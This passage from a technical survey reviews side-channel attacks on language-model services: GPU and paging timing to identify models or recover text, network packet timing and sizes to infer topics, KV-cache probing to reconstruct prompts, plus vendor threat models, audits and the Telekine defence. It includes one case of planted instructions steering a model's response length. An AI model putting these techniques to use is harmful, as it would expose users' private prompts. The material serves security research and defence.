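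Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running. They made 100 recordings of about 48 seconds each for every model and tested five classifiers on recordings left out of training. The F1 scores ranged from 91.9% to 93.7%, while random guessing would give about 5%. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and included translation and summarisation models as well as chatbots.

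They also trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial provider. It was right 72% of the time. These fingerprints seem to transfer better than the website classifiers of Side and colleagues, though both machines in this test had the same type of GPU.

The cross-cloud classifier relied on the burst of activity when the model loaded. A service normally loads a model once and then answers requests for hours or days. An attacker who arrived later would miss this burst and might do much worse.

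To estimate the number of tokens, Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded Google's Gemma 3 1B as it answered 20 prompts, one at a time. The answers were 9 to 128 tokens long. The attacker looked for a pattern of delays that marked the end of the work and used a linear fit to convert its position into a token count. On recordings left out of training, the estimate was off by an average of 4.6 tokens. Those recordings appear to cover the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the result is weaker evidence of how accurate the estimate would be on prompts the attacker has never seen.

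The model's slow speed also made the token count easier to estimate. Gemma took about a third of a second per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.5 seconds. The same timing error on a model producing 50 tokens a second would put the estimate off by about 75 tokens. The recordings also show a GPU process starting before each answer and shutting down afterwards. A server that keeps one process running would not produce these markers, so the attacker would need another way to find the end of an answer.

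The delays also revealed activity on the CPU. When the victim ran one of 25 standard CPU benchmarks without using the GPU, the best classifier identified the benchmark with an F1 score of 89%. A co-tenant might therefore detect other work on the server, such as preparing documents for a model, though the experiment didn't test this.

The GH200's counters also leak information, independently of the driver. All partitions share only 256 counters. If the victim's memory use causes the GPU to reassign the attacker's counter, the count of the attacker's reads restarts and the attacker's page doesn't move when expected. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this to identify ten GPU programs with an F1 score of 94.5%, but only after changing how those programs allocated memory so that they used the counters.

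NVIDIA doesn't consider these leaks a security issue. Cloud customers with separate virtual machines probably wouldn't face the same driver delays, because each would run its own driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say the leak might instead occur in the host software that manages those drivers, but they couldn't test this because NVIDIA doesn't support that form of sharing on Arm processors.

### Paging experts out of memory

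Operating systems can move memory pages to disk and fetch them back when a program needs them, which takes longer than reading pages already in memory. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to find out which experts a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. They attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite running on a CPU. The model has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token.

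Before the model produces a token, the attacker asks Linux to move the first page of every expert out of memory. The model then brings back the pages of the experts it uses. The attacker reads all the pages and times each read. Pages already back in memory are faster to read than pages that still have to come from disk, so a fast read means that the model probably used that expert.

The attack depends on an unusual degree of sharing. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker and victim run on the same CPU core and use the same physical pages for the library that supplies the expert modules. Programs often share a library's code, but here they must also share the experts' data. The attacker must also synchronize with the victim so that it can clear and check the pages around every token.

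Under these conditions, the attack identified 99.2% of the experts in use. A token uses 156 experts across the 26 layers, so the attacker would get about one of them wrong. Accuracy fell to 91.2% when one other user ran the same model on the machine, and to about 81% with three or four other users. At 81%, the attacker would get roughly 29 of the 156 wrong.

### Recovering text from expert choices

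The experts matter because the router chooses them partly by the meaning of the text. Ding and colleagues found that the use of 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, the use of only 85 experts differed.

Individual tokens leave much more specific patterns. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so a single layer's choice could carry up to 26 bits. Distinguishing the 39,867 different output tokens in one of the test collections takes about 15 bits. The choices in one layer don't use all those combinations equally, but the attacker can combine the choices from 26 layers.

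Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each output token from its experts. It recovered 93.6% of the tokens in the collection tested when given a perfect record of the experts, and 92.8% when given the record obtained by paging. Some errors hardly changed the meaning, such as "home" for "house", but others changed important facts, such as 1989 for 1999.

The attacker needs training text that resembles the victim's. When the training and test text came from different collections, such as medical and financial questions, the classifier recovered between 68% and 86% of tokens from a perfect record of the experts. Training on three collections together brought the share recovered back to about 92%, but recording the experts for that much text took 193 hours. The attacker would have to do this only once for each model.

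In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a general collection of web pages, using only the expert choices. A network that predicted tokens without using the rest of the passage recovered 63.1%, so much of the improvement probably came from context. They trained on 100 million tokens. Adding noise to the expert choices reduced the recovery but didn't stop it. They discuss side channels as one way to obtain the choices, but their result assumes the attacker already has them.

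A TEE should block the paging attack by another tenant, because the victim's private memory would no longer share pages with the attacker's. A hostile host might still learn which experts a model reads from the CPU's memory, using the method that exposes a tokenizer's lookups. ORAM would hide the addresses of those reads. The paging attack uses timing only to learn an address, so making every read equally slow would also remove the signal.

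Recovering text would be much harder for an observer who could only time encrypted expert fetches to a GPU. The fetches are all the same size, and an expert already in GPU memory causes no fetch. The observer would have to work from the pattern of fetches without knowing which experts were fetched. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Nuriyev and Kulp measured how much text that pattern would reveal.

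## Measurements of deployed language-model services over the network

When a language-model service streams its answer, the server usually sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. A network eavesdropper can therefore use the gap between two packets to estimate how long the server took to compute the next piece, although changes in network delay make the estimate less accurate. The eavesdropper can't watch the model fetch its experts or time the movement of memory pages.

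Language models generate tokens slowly enough that the gaps between them can be measured across the internet. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, note that classical timing attacks have to detect differences of microseconds, whereas a large model often spends a fraction of a second on one token. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten fairly small models on their own server and found that the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model.

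The size of each packet increases with the length of the text inside. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used only these lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and infer the topic of 55%. Many later studies combine packet sizes with timing.

### Predictable text arrives faster

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, then continues from there. Packet timing therefore depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each check takes 40 milliseconds. The server sends four tokens every 40 milliseconds while the model counts "1, 2, 3, 4", because nearly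 every draft is right, but only one or two while it lists random numbers, because most drafts are wrong.

Carlini and Nasr first tried five open-source methods of this kind on their own server. From about ten observed messages, their classifiers distinguished medical conversations from programming ones with 89.5% to 99.8% success.

Carlini and Nasr then checked whether OpenAI's models also ran faster on predictable text. They timed the first 100 tokens of easy answers, such as counting to 100, and of hard ones, such as a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. They couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using, but the attack doesn't depend on knowing it.

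Their simplest attack on a commercial model distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers. A classifier trained on 500 answers from GPT-3.5 correctly identified the request for 94.7% of another 500. This is an easy case because the answers to the two requests differ greatly in predictability.

The same attack on Claude 3 Opus at first succeeded only 60% of the time. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets no longer matched the gaps between tokens. However, each token added about 150 bytes of formatting, so a packet's size showed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct the timings, the attack succeeded every time.

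The tests on the ChatGPT website were closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked 40 medical or programming questions, 20 times each, and a classifier inferred the topic from a single answer with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It also identified which of ten languages a story was in 49% and 48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The conversion used earlier for image classes gives gains of about 0.7 bits for the topic and 2.3 bits for the language. Both tests used packet sizes as well as times. The topic classifier may also have recognised individual questions, if the same ones appeared in its training and test data.

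Timing patterns can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day's recordings and tested them for a month. The attacks on Claude worked throughout, while those on GPT-4 slowly lost accuracy. Those on GPT-3.5 fell suddenly to chance after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

An attacker who can make the victim's software send the same hidden text repeatedly, with a different ending each time, can combine the timings to infer the text. Carlini and Nasr used this method to recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from open-source systems.

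*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) examined how specific these patterns are to a prompt. The experiment ran 50 medical questions twice and recorded how many tokens the model produced in each step. The token counts from two runs of the same question had a similarity of 0.9 to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for different questions. The attack uses packet sizes instead of token counts, because an observer can't count encrypted tokens directly. With EAGLE, one of four versions of speculative decoding in the study, the attack identified 77.6% of prompts at a temperature of 0.3, where the model's answers vary only a little. At a temperature of 1.0, this fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. These tests used research prototypes and vLLM rather than commercial services.

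### What the length of an answer reveals

The total time can be informative even when the observer can't see individual gaps. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) uses it to estimate the number of tokens, as the co-tenants in the memory experiments did. A network observer can do this more easily because it sees the request leave and the response arrive.

Suppose a program labels product reviews as positive or negative and explains its choice, typically using 40 tokens for a positive label and 60 for a negative one. At 50 tokens a second, the answers take 0.8 and 1.2 seconds. An observer who has used the same program can learn these averages and guess the label of someone else's review from how long the answer takes.

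Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that explanations were longer for some labels than for others in tens of classification tasks. The label with the longer explanation varied by task. In an attack on GPT-4o over the internet, they inferred the label with a success rate of 74.7%, compared with 86.9% when they knew the exact number of tokens. The prompts in these tests apparently included examples with a longer explanation for one label. Such examples raised success rates by 15% on average, so a service whose prompts treat the labels equally would probably leak less.

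The observer could also infer the target language of translations. Tokenizers often split text in less common languages into more pieces, up to 13 times as many as for English. The observer estimates the number of tokens from the response time and the length of the text from packet sizes, then calculates the average number of bytes per token. The ratio of output length to input length also differs between languages. Across three translation models on Amazon's servers, the average precision was between 75.8% and 83.2% with up to 13 possible languages. Using exact token counts instead of estimates from timing gave almost the same results. However, the observer could combine up to 50 translations by one user rather than relying on a single request.

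Speculative decoding makes it harder to estimate an answer's length from the time it takes. On the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a difficult answer could take as long as an easy one with twice as many tokens.

### Finding one topic in a provider's traffic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one sensitive topic from the encrypted traffic of 28 commercial models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral and xAI.

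The target topic was the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to every model. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. Extra spaces between words made every prompt different, which reduced the chance that a cached prompt would affect the timing. They trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the target question and tested them on the other 20.

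The researchers compared a classifier that combined many decision trees, a recurrent neural network, and an adapted version of BERT, an older language model. The adapted BERT read each packet size and each gap as if it were a word. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic) as the attacker lowers the threshold to catch more of them. Guessing would score about 50%, because nearly half the recordings were about money laundering.

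The best attack scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. With timing alone, the best classifier for each model scored between 57.6% and 85.4%, with a median of about 72%. The table gives the best score from the three classifiers for six of the models.

| Model | Timing only | Size only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
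| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 85.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |

The near-perfect scores came from packet sizes, and adding timing barely changed them. Claude 3 Haiku is the clearest case where combining sizes and timing revealed more than either alone. Its server sent about six tokens at a time, so the classifier may have used the sizes to interpret the gaps between packets, as Carlini and Nasr did with Claude 3 Opus.

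Attacks using timing did better than attacks using size on three Gemini models and on Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time and the two Gemini 1.5 models about 55, which would hide the lengths of individual tokens. This can't explain the result for Phi-3.5, which sent one token at a time. The leak also depends on which company runs the model. Attacks using timing alone scored 77.8% on GPT-4.1 nano when OpenAI ran it and 85.4% when Microsoft did.

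### One target in 10,000 conversations

Few people in real traffic would be asking about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the precision (the share of flagged conversations that are targets) an attacker would get with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. If a classifier catches a share r of the targets and wrongly flags a share f of the unrelated conversations, its precision is r/(r + 10,000f). To reach 50% precision, an attacker who catches 20% of the targets can wrongly flag only one unrelated conversation in 50,000.

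The precision projected from a much smaller test was 100% for 17 of the 28 models at 20% recall, and for eight models at 50% recall. These figures imply that each test included about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, and that the classifier flagged none of them. One false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 50% recall to 10.5%, the figure reported for four other models.

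Although 2,300 questions produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about one in 800. At that rate, an attacker would wrongly flag about 13 of the 10,000 unrelated conversations, and at 20% recall, fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. Microsoft, which employs both researchers, also warns that the volume and variety of the data limit these estimates. McDonald and Bar Or give no such projection for timing alone.

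The choice of topic may also have made the attack easier. All 100 target questions are similar to "Is money laundering illegal?", and their answers probably have much in common. Most Quora questions would produce quite different answers. Distinguishing questions about money laundering from questions about tax evasion or fraud would be a harder test.

An attacker could collect more data than the researchers did. In a larger test on GPT-4o with 121,111 recordings, accuracy kept improving as the training set grew. Changing the temperature had no statistically significant effect on the attack, although it greatly weakened attempts to recognise exact prompts from speculative decoding. A topic classifier may be less sensitive to temperature because it learns from many different answers.

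McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025 and collected their main results before any fixes. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had changed their services. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text to each response packet, which disguises its size but isn't designed to change when it is sent. For those three services, the timing-only scores are probably a better guide to the remaining leak than the near-perfect scores.

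### Later studies of streamed answers

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how several models' answers were delivered. They noted that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots already sent padded packets of several thousand bytes, and they attacked other set-ups. One attack used only the number of tokens that arrived together. DeepSeek's chatbot sent each token in its own packet, so an observer could count the tokens in a group by counting the packets that arrived close together. On developer APIs, one packet could hold several tokens, so the observer had to estimate the number from the packet's size.

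The classifiers had to choose between ten medical topics or ten legal ones. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Service | Tokens per group, medical | Tokens per group, legal | With text lengths, medical | With text lengths, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

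DeepSeek's model can predict more than one token per step, and its groups usually held one to three tokens, depending on the text. In the GPT-4o traffic, 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, so the grouping revealed almost nothing. This is consistent with the earlier success on the ChatGPT website, where the attack also used packet sizes and the time between packets. *NetEcho* partly reconstructed the groups from the services' unencrypted answers, which may have given cleaner data than an eavesdropper would get.

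Pouryousef and colleagues hosted all ten models themselves, which let them control the conditions more closely, but their results don't measure a commercial service or the effect of internet delays. They sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. The prompts covered six categories, including programming, mathematics, summaries and adversarial requests. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 of the prompts and tested whether it could identify the categories of the other 12.

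Using only the timing of the response, the classifier identified the prompt's category correctly 55.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Packet sizes alone gave 49.1%, and all the response data together gave 67.4%. Removing the timing data lowered accuracy to 60.1%, so timing contained information that the other measurements didn't. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, whose answers had similar gaps between packets. With only ten prompts in each category, it is hard to know how well these results would apply to other prompts.

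Timing alone also correctly identified the responding model 66.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing among the ten. In another test, teams of AI agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts, and each agent sent requests to a language model. A classifier that used the timing, order and direction of the packets, but not their sizes or data volumes, identified the kind of task with a balanced accuracy of 54.0% or 58.7%, depending on how the agents coordinated. All the agents used the same small model, so differences between models couldn't have helped the classifier.

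### A quick first token from a shared cache

An attacker can also learn about other customers' prompts without seeing their packets, by sending requests and timing the answers. A model computes KV-cache entries for each token in a prompt, and these depend only on the text up to that token. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those entries and start answering sooner. A quick first token therefore suggests that the server recently processed a prompt with the same beginning, which may have come from another customer if customers share the cache.

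In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much reusing KV-cache entries shortens the time to the first token, using a 7-billion-parameter model running in vLLM on an NVIDIA A100. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed the prompt from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused the entries. The difference of about 117 milliseconds is saved computation. vLLM normally keeps these entries in GPU memory, so reusing them requires almost no data transfer.

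I/O adds to the delay when the server keeps the cached entries in host memory or on disk. For example, loading 120 MB of entries at the 9.41 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies would take about 13 milliseconds, so the first token would arrive after about 46 milliseconds. Reading them from a disk at 2 GB/s would take 60 milliseconds and raise the total to at least 93 milliseconds. An attacker who could tell these cases apart might also learn how recently someone had used the prompt, because a server may move older entries to slower storage. Slower copies in confidential mode would make prompts cached in host memory easier to distinguish from those cached in GPU memory, but harder to distinguish from uncached prompts.

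*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested commercial services in the second half of 2024. It compared response times for prompts whose beginnings should have been cached with times for prompts whose beginnings should not. It detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache between customers. In most cases, one earlier request was enough to make the difference detectable. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared cache entries only within an organisation, as documented, which suggests that the test worked.

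OpenAI shared a cache between customers for one embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and fixed this after the auditors reported it. The auditors also inferred from the timing that this model reads text in one direction, as most chatbots do, because the cached beginning of a prompt can be reused only if later text can't change it. The audit is direct evidence that deployed services leaked cache matches, but the auditors sent both the original prompts and the matching ones, and didn't recover a stranger's prompt.

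PromptPeek, an attack presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *I Know What You Asked* (2025), reconstructs prompts one token at a time. It targets serving programs that share a cache between users and answer the waiting request with the longest cached match first. *Mirage* (2026) explains how the order of the answers reveals the match. For example, an attacker who knows that a prompt begins "My account number is" sends ten requests that each add a different digit. The request with the correct digit matches one more token than the others, so its answer comes back first. The attacker keeps that digit and guesses the next one.

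Addagada reports a success rate of 99% to 100% for PromptPeek against the serving program SGLang, and describes the attack as a comparison of first-token delays. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) instead attributes it to changes in serving order. In Addagada's measurements, one extra matching token saves only about 0.06 milliseconds of computation on average, which would be hard to detect over a network. But when several requests are waiting, the same match can move one ahead of the others and create a much longer delay between their answers.

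Current versions of vLLM compare prompts in blocks of at least 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any match. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many business applications put the user's details into a fixed template. If the only unknown part is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and checking whether one particular account is in the cache takes a single request. According to Addagada, the InputSnatch attack on templates recovered the name of a disease 62% of the time under realistic limits on time and requests, but descriptions of symptoms only 13.5% of the time.

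## What specifications, vendors and audits say about timing

Companies that sell protected hardware or private AI services publish threat models, which describe the attackers a product should withstand and the attacks it doesn't cover. Customers can see from these which leaks the vendor has committed to prevent, but not how much an attacker could learn. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation as one of six open problems for confidential computing, so a vendor that promised to stop it completely would be promising more than researchers can yet deliver.

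### Encryption on the PCIe link

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver encrypts data before the GPU fetches it. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has also defined Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which lets devices encrypt the link in hardware. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, the group released IDE in late 2021 to protect against skilled attackers with sophisticated tools and direct access to the machine. The customer who attached a PCIe analyser in the Hermes attack is such an attacker.

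Cadence, a chip-design company, lists three protections for PCIe packets: confidentiality, integrity and replay protection. IDE applies "encryption of TLP Data Payload and authenticated integrity protection of entire TLP", where a TLP is one PCIe packet. IDE therefore protects the header against tampering but leaves it readable, including the packet's type, address and length.

None of these protections affects packet timing, so someone with a probe on an IDE link could still distinguish the two requests in the earlier ten-block example.

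PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the packet header. Design & Reuse's *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (2024) describes it as a defence against side-channel attacks that read information from the headers. The option hides a few bytes of the address and the fields that mark which bytes at either end of a transfer are in use. It doesn't hide the packet's length or when it was sent.

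An IDE stream can also pass through a PCIe switch, so the contention that Tan and colleagues measured should remain.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes three weaknesses in the IDE specification. One is a missing check that may let an attacker reorder packets and make the receiver process old data. The other two can also make a device accept stale or incorrect data. Fixing them would make IDE better at detecting interference, but wouldn't affect what an observer learns by watching.

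Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO use IDE to let approved devices exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine's private memory. Removing the staging buffer would give the host one less place to watch, but someone with a probe on the link could still time the packets.

### What NVIDIA and AMD exclude

NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of its confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues pieced together the details from patents, driver code and experiments. In their threat model, attackers may control the host and "monitor and manipulate the traffic on the CPU-GPU interconnects". The researchers exclude attacks on availability and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal connections.

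Timing isn't on that list of exclusions, and the threat model gives an attacker ample power to time transfers from the host. But the mode's guarantee of confidentiality and integrity for "data in use" leaves unclear whether the duration of a transfer counts as protected data. Gu and colleagues treated timing as a security matter and reported the size-dependent transfer times to NVIDIA with their other findings.

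The lack of documentation also makes it hard to rule out other sources of timing information. Gu and colleagues read the whole range of control registers that an H100 exposes to the host, in about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. No public document explains what each register does. Many may hold fixed settings, but any that changed with the GPU's workload would give the host another event to time. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why they must stay readable.

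AMD's exclusion is more explicit, at least as Meta reports it in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta writes that AMD puts several classes of attack out of scope for SEV-SNP, most prominently "side-channel attacks such as Prime and Probe". In Prime and Probe, an attacker fills part of the processor's cache, lets the victim run, and then times its own reads to find out which entries the victim displaced.

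The exclusion therefore covers at least one kind of timing attack. AMD's wording doesn't show whether it also covers the timing of disk or GPU traffic. Meta writes that operators can compensate with other controls or, in some cases, with software immune to such attacks. Whoever builds the service then has to add the protection, as Lee and colleagues did by putting a tokenizer's tables in an ORAM.

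SEV-SNP includes Secure TSC, which gives the virtual machine a clock that the host can't alter. Meta uses it to stop a malicious host from making expired software look current. Like the restrictions on the GPU's timers, it doesn't affect the host's own clock.

### NVIDIA's reply on page migration

*PAGE404* describes a timing attack that crosses the partitions of a shared GPU. It reports that NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue, saying that the leakage was coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink.

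Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, because the tenants compete for the GPU's driver and access counters. They add that on systems with several GH200s, one tenant's use of the driver could delay another's page migrations even without a shared physical connection.

Their reply addresses the NVLink argument. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is more defensible, since the attack recovered no text. Identifying the model may not harm an operator who already discloses which model it runs, but the length of a response can also reveal a refusal.

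Two cooperating programs used the channel to send more than 8,000 bits a second between partitions. An ordinary victim program leaks far less because it isn't designed to signal, but malicious software inside a tenant's partition could use the channel to send data out.

### Google's address-hiding relay

Google's Private AI Compute runs AI features for phones on Google's servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) doesn't mention timing. It says that an attacker who defeated every other protection would still have to pick out one user's data from all the network traffic, and that Google makes this "computationally infeasible".

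The design separates a user's identity from their request. An issuance server checks that the device is genuine and signs a token for it. The device disguises the token before sending it for signing and removes the disguise afterwards, so Google can't match the signed token to the device that requested it. A proxy run by Cloudflare or Fastly then hides the device's internet address from the inference server.

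| Party | What it knows about the user | What it knows about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance server (Google) | The device's certificates | When the device asked for a token |
| Proxy (Cloudflare or Fastly) | The internet address | When encrypted packets passed, and their sizes |
| Inference server (Google) | Neither | When the request arrived, and its contents if an attacker breaks into the server |

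Google commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding titled "Timing-Based Side-Channel Attacks Can Unmask Users". Google runs both the issuance server and the inference server, so an insider could compare the times in the two servers' records.

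The inference server sends the device a one-time number, which the device has to use in another exchange with the issuance server before it can submit a prompt. Only devices that contacted the issuance server after the number was sent and before the prompt arrived could have sent that prompt. If only one did, Google would know which device it was.

This protects users better when more of them are active. If 1,000 devices a second contacted the issuance server and the interval lasted half a second, the insider would have about 500 other candidates. If only two devices a second made contact, there would be one other candidate on average.

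Combining several requests from the same user would be much more effective, but Google's short sessions make that difficult because they contain nothing that links the requests. Suppose an insider could link them anyway, and the service had a million equally active users. Each of the 500 other users who were candidates for one request would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of also being a candidate for the next. On average, only 0.25 of them would remain after two requests, so the insider could often identify the user.

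Anderson and colleagues give examples of behaviour that could make a user recognisable, such as regularly uploading large documents or always sending two requests at once. A user who sends a large query followed by another could also be recognisable, because the time between the two visits to the issuance server might match the time the model spent on the large query.

NCC Group rated the overall risk Medium and the exploitability Low. On its scale, Medium means either a large-scale breach that is difficult to carry out or an easy compromise of a small part of the system. None of the 11 findings was rated higher. NCC Group still calls timing attacks "the most prominent risk to the privacy of users", because they are hard to detect and one insider could in principle carry them out alone. Unmasking arbitrary users through the proxy would require Google to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly,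 and NCC Group rated that risk Informational.

Google replied that the risk is theoretical and that many users add "a significant amount of noise". The reviewers agree that heavy traffic makes the attack harder, and understood that Google was developing a mitigation. But Google's phrase "computationally infeasible" describes the tokens more accurately than the whole system, because the tokens remain unlinkable however few people use the service, while the protection against timing attacks weakens whenever traffic falls.

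The consultants based this finding on an analysis of the relay's design, using Google's documents and walkthroughs. They do not report trying to unmask a user. Their review excluded the AMD platform beneath the servers, so it provides no evidence about what a hostile host could learn from memory or disk traffic.

Anderson and colleagues also point out that Google doesn't pad messages, so ciphertext size reveals the length of each request and response. They consider this leak generally unexploitable on its own and suggest padding for especially sensitive applications. Padding would hide a message's length but not when the phone sent it, which can also be informative because a phone may request a summary just after a call or an email arrives. If an application streamed its answers, an observer would also get a series of message sizes and time gaps like those that revealed topics in *Whisper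 Leak*.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's service offers features such as summaries of unread WhatsApp messages. It uses anonymous credentials and a relay run by Fastly to separate users from their requests, much as Google does.

Meta makes an explicit promise about traffic analysis on one path inside the service, between the program that coordinates requests and any models that classify their inputs. If a model returned a longer message when it found a problem, someone watching the encrypted traffic could infer its decision. Meta says it designed the service so that its own staff can't observe "information, such as size of the traffic" that would reveal a classifier's output. Size is only an example in this wording, which is broad enough to include timing, so padding all replies to the same size wouldn't fulfil the promise if replies for one decision consistently arrived sooner.

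Meta's threat tables have no entry for the timing of traffic. One entry covers insiders who try to identify users through side channels from the phone, and its remedy is to limit logging on the phone. Meta describes the listed threats as "not exhaustive", so the omission doesn't mean Meta has ruled timing out as a threat.

NCC Group reviewed this service too, over 115 person-days. In its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) conclude that any practical version has "some unavoidable risk of traffic analysis". The relay's operator can't read the requests but can see where each encrypted exchange begins and ends. The operator could also delay some users' traffic and look for patterns that make them less anonymous. For example, if the operator delayed one phone's request by two seconds and someone at Meta saw a request arrive two seconds late,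 they could match the two by sharing records.

The report finds that the encryption doesn't hide the length of messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues think Meta could reduce this risk slightly but not eliminate it. They also warn that a malicious member of a conversation could plant instructions that make the model produce a response of a recognisable length. A network eavesdropper watching for that length might then learn who had summarised the conversation. Padding responses to a few standard sizes would make this harder, but the eavesdropper could still use the time taken to generate the summary as the signal.

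The findings the reviewers called most notable concerned unnecessary network interfaces, outdated software images and how Meta distributed encryption keys. Meta addressed all three.

Another security company, Trail of Bits, found 28 issues in the same service, eight of them high severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). One high-severity issue concerned attestation, the signed evidence of which software a server is running. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that this evidence originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. An attacker who extracted a server's keys once, perhaps through a side channel, could therefore have reused them with the old evidence indefinitely. Phones now supply a fresh random value for each connection. This limits the damage from a side channel that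 exposes keys, but it doesn't stop an eavesdropper from timing encrypted traffic, which requires no keys.

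## Tests of defences and their costs

Defences that hide timing usually make a system wait or send data it doesn't need, so one that works may still be too slow or use too much bandwidth to be practical. Hunt and colleagues built Telekine to stop their own attack on encrypted images. It sends the traffic between a program and a cloud GPU at a fixed rate.

### How Telekine hides the timing of GPU commands

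Telekine moves the program and its GPU libraries from the cloud to the user's computer, because this software is large and hard to protect against a hostile host. The GPU, which must have a TEE, stays in the cloud, where an untrusted relay program passes it encrypted commands.

Software on the user's computer reduces the program's GPU work to two kinds of command, kernel launches and copies, and then does the following.

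1. It puts kernel launches in one queue and copies in two others, one for each direction. The host can tell these three types of traffic apart anyway, so each type gets its own schedule.
2. It pads every launch to 320 bytes, and splits or pads every copy to a standard size.
3. At set times, it sends a fixed number of commands from each queue.
4. If a queue is empty, it sends a launch that does nothing or a copy of dummy data.
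5. It uses tagged buffers on the GPU to keep the real commands in the right order.

Telekine needs the tagged buffers because a GPU normally keeps commands in order by making a copy wait for earlier kernels, so the host can observe when those kernels finish. In Telekine, copies never wait for the program's kernels. Any waiting happens inside the GPU, where the host can't observe it.

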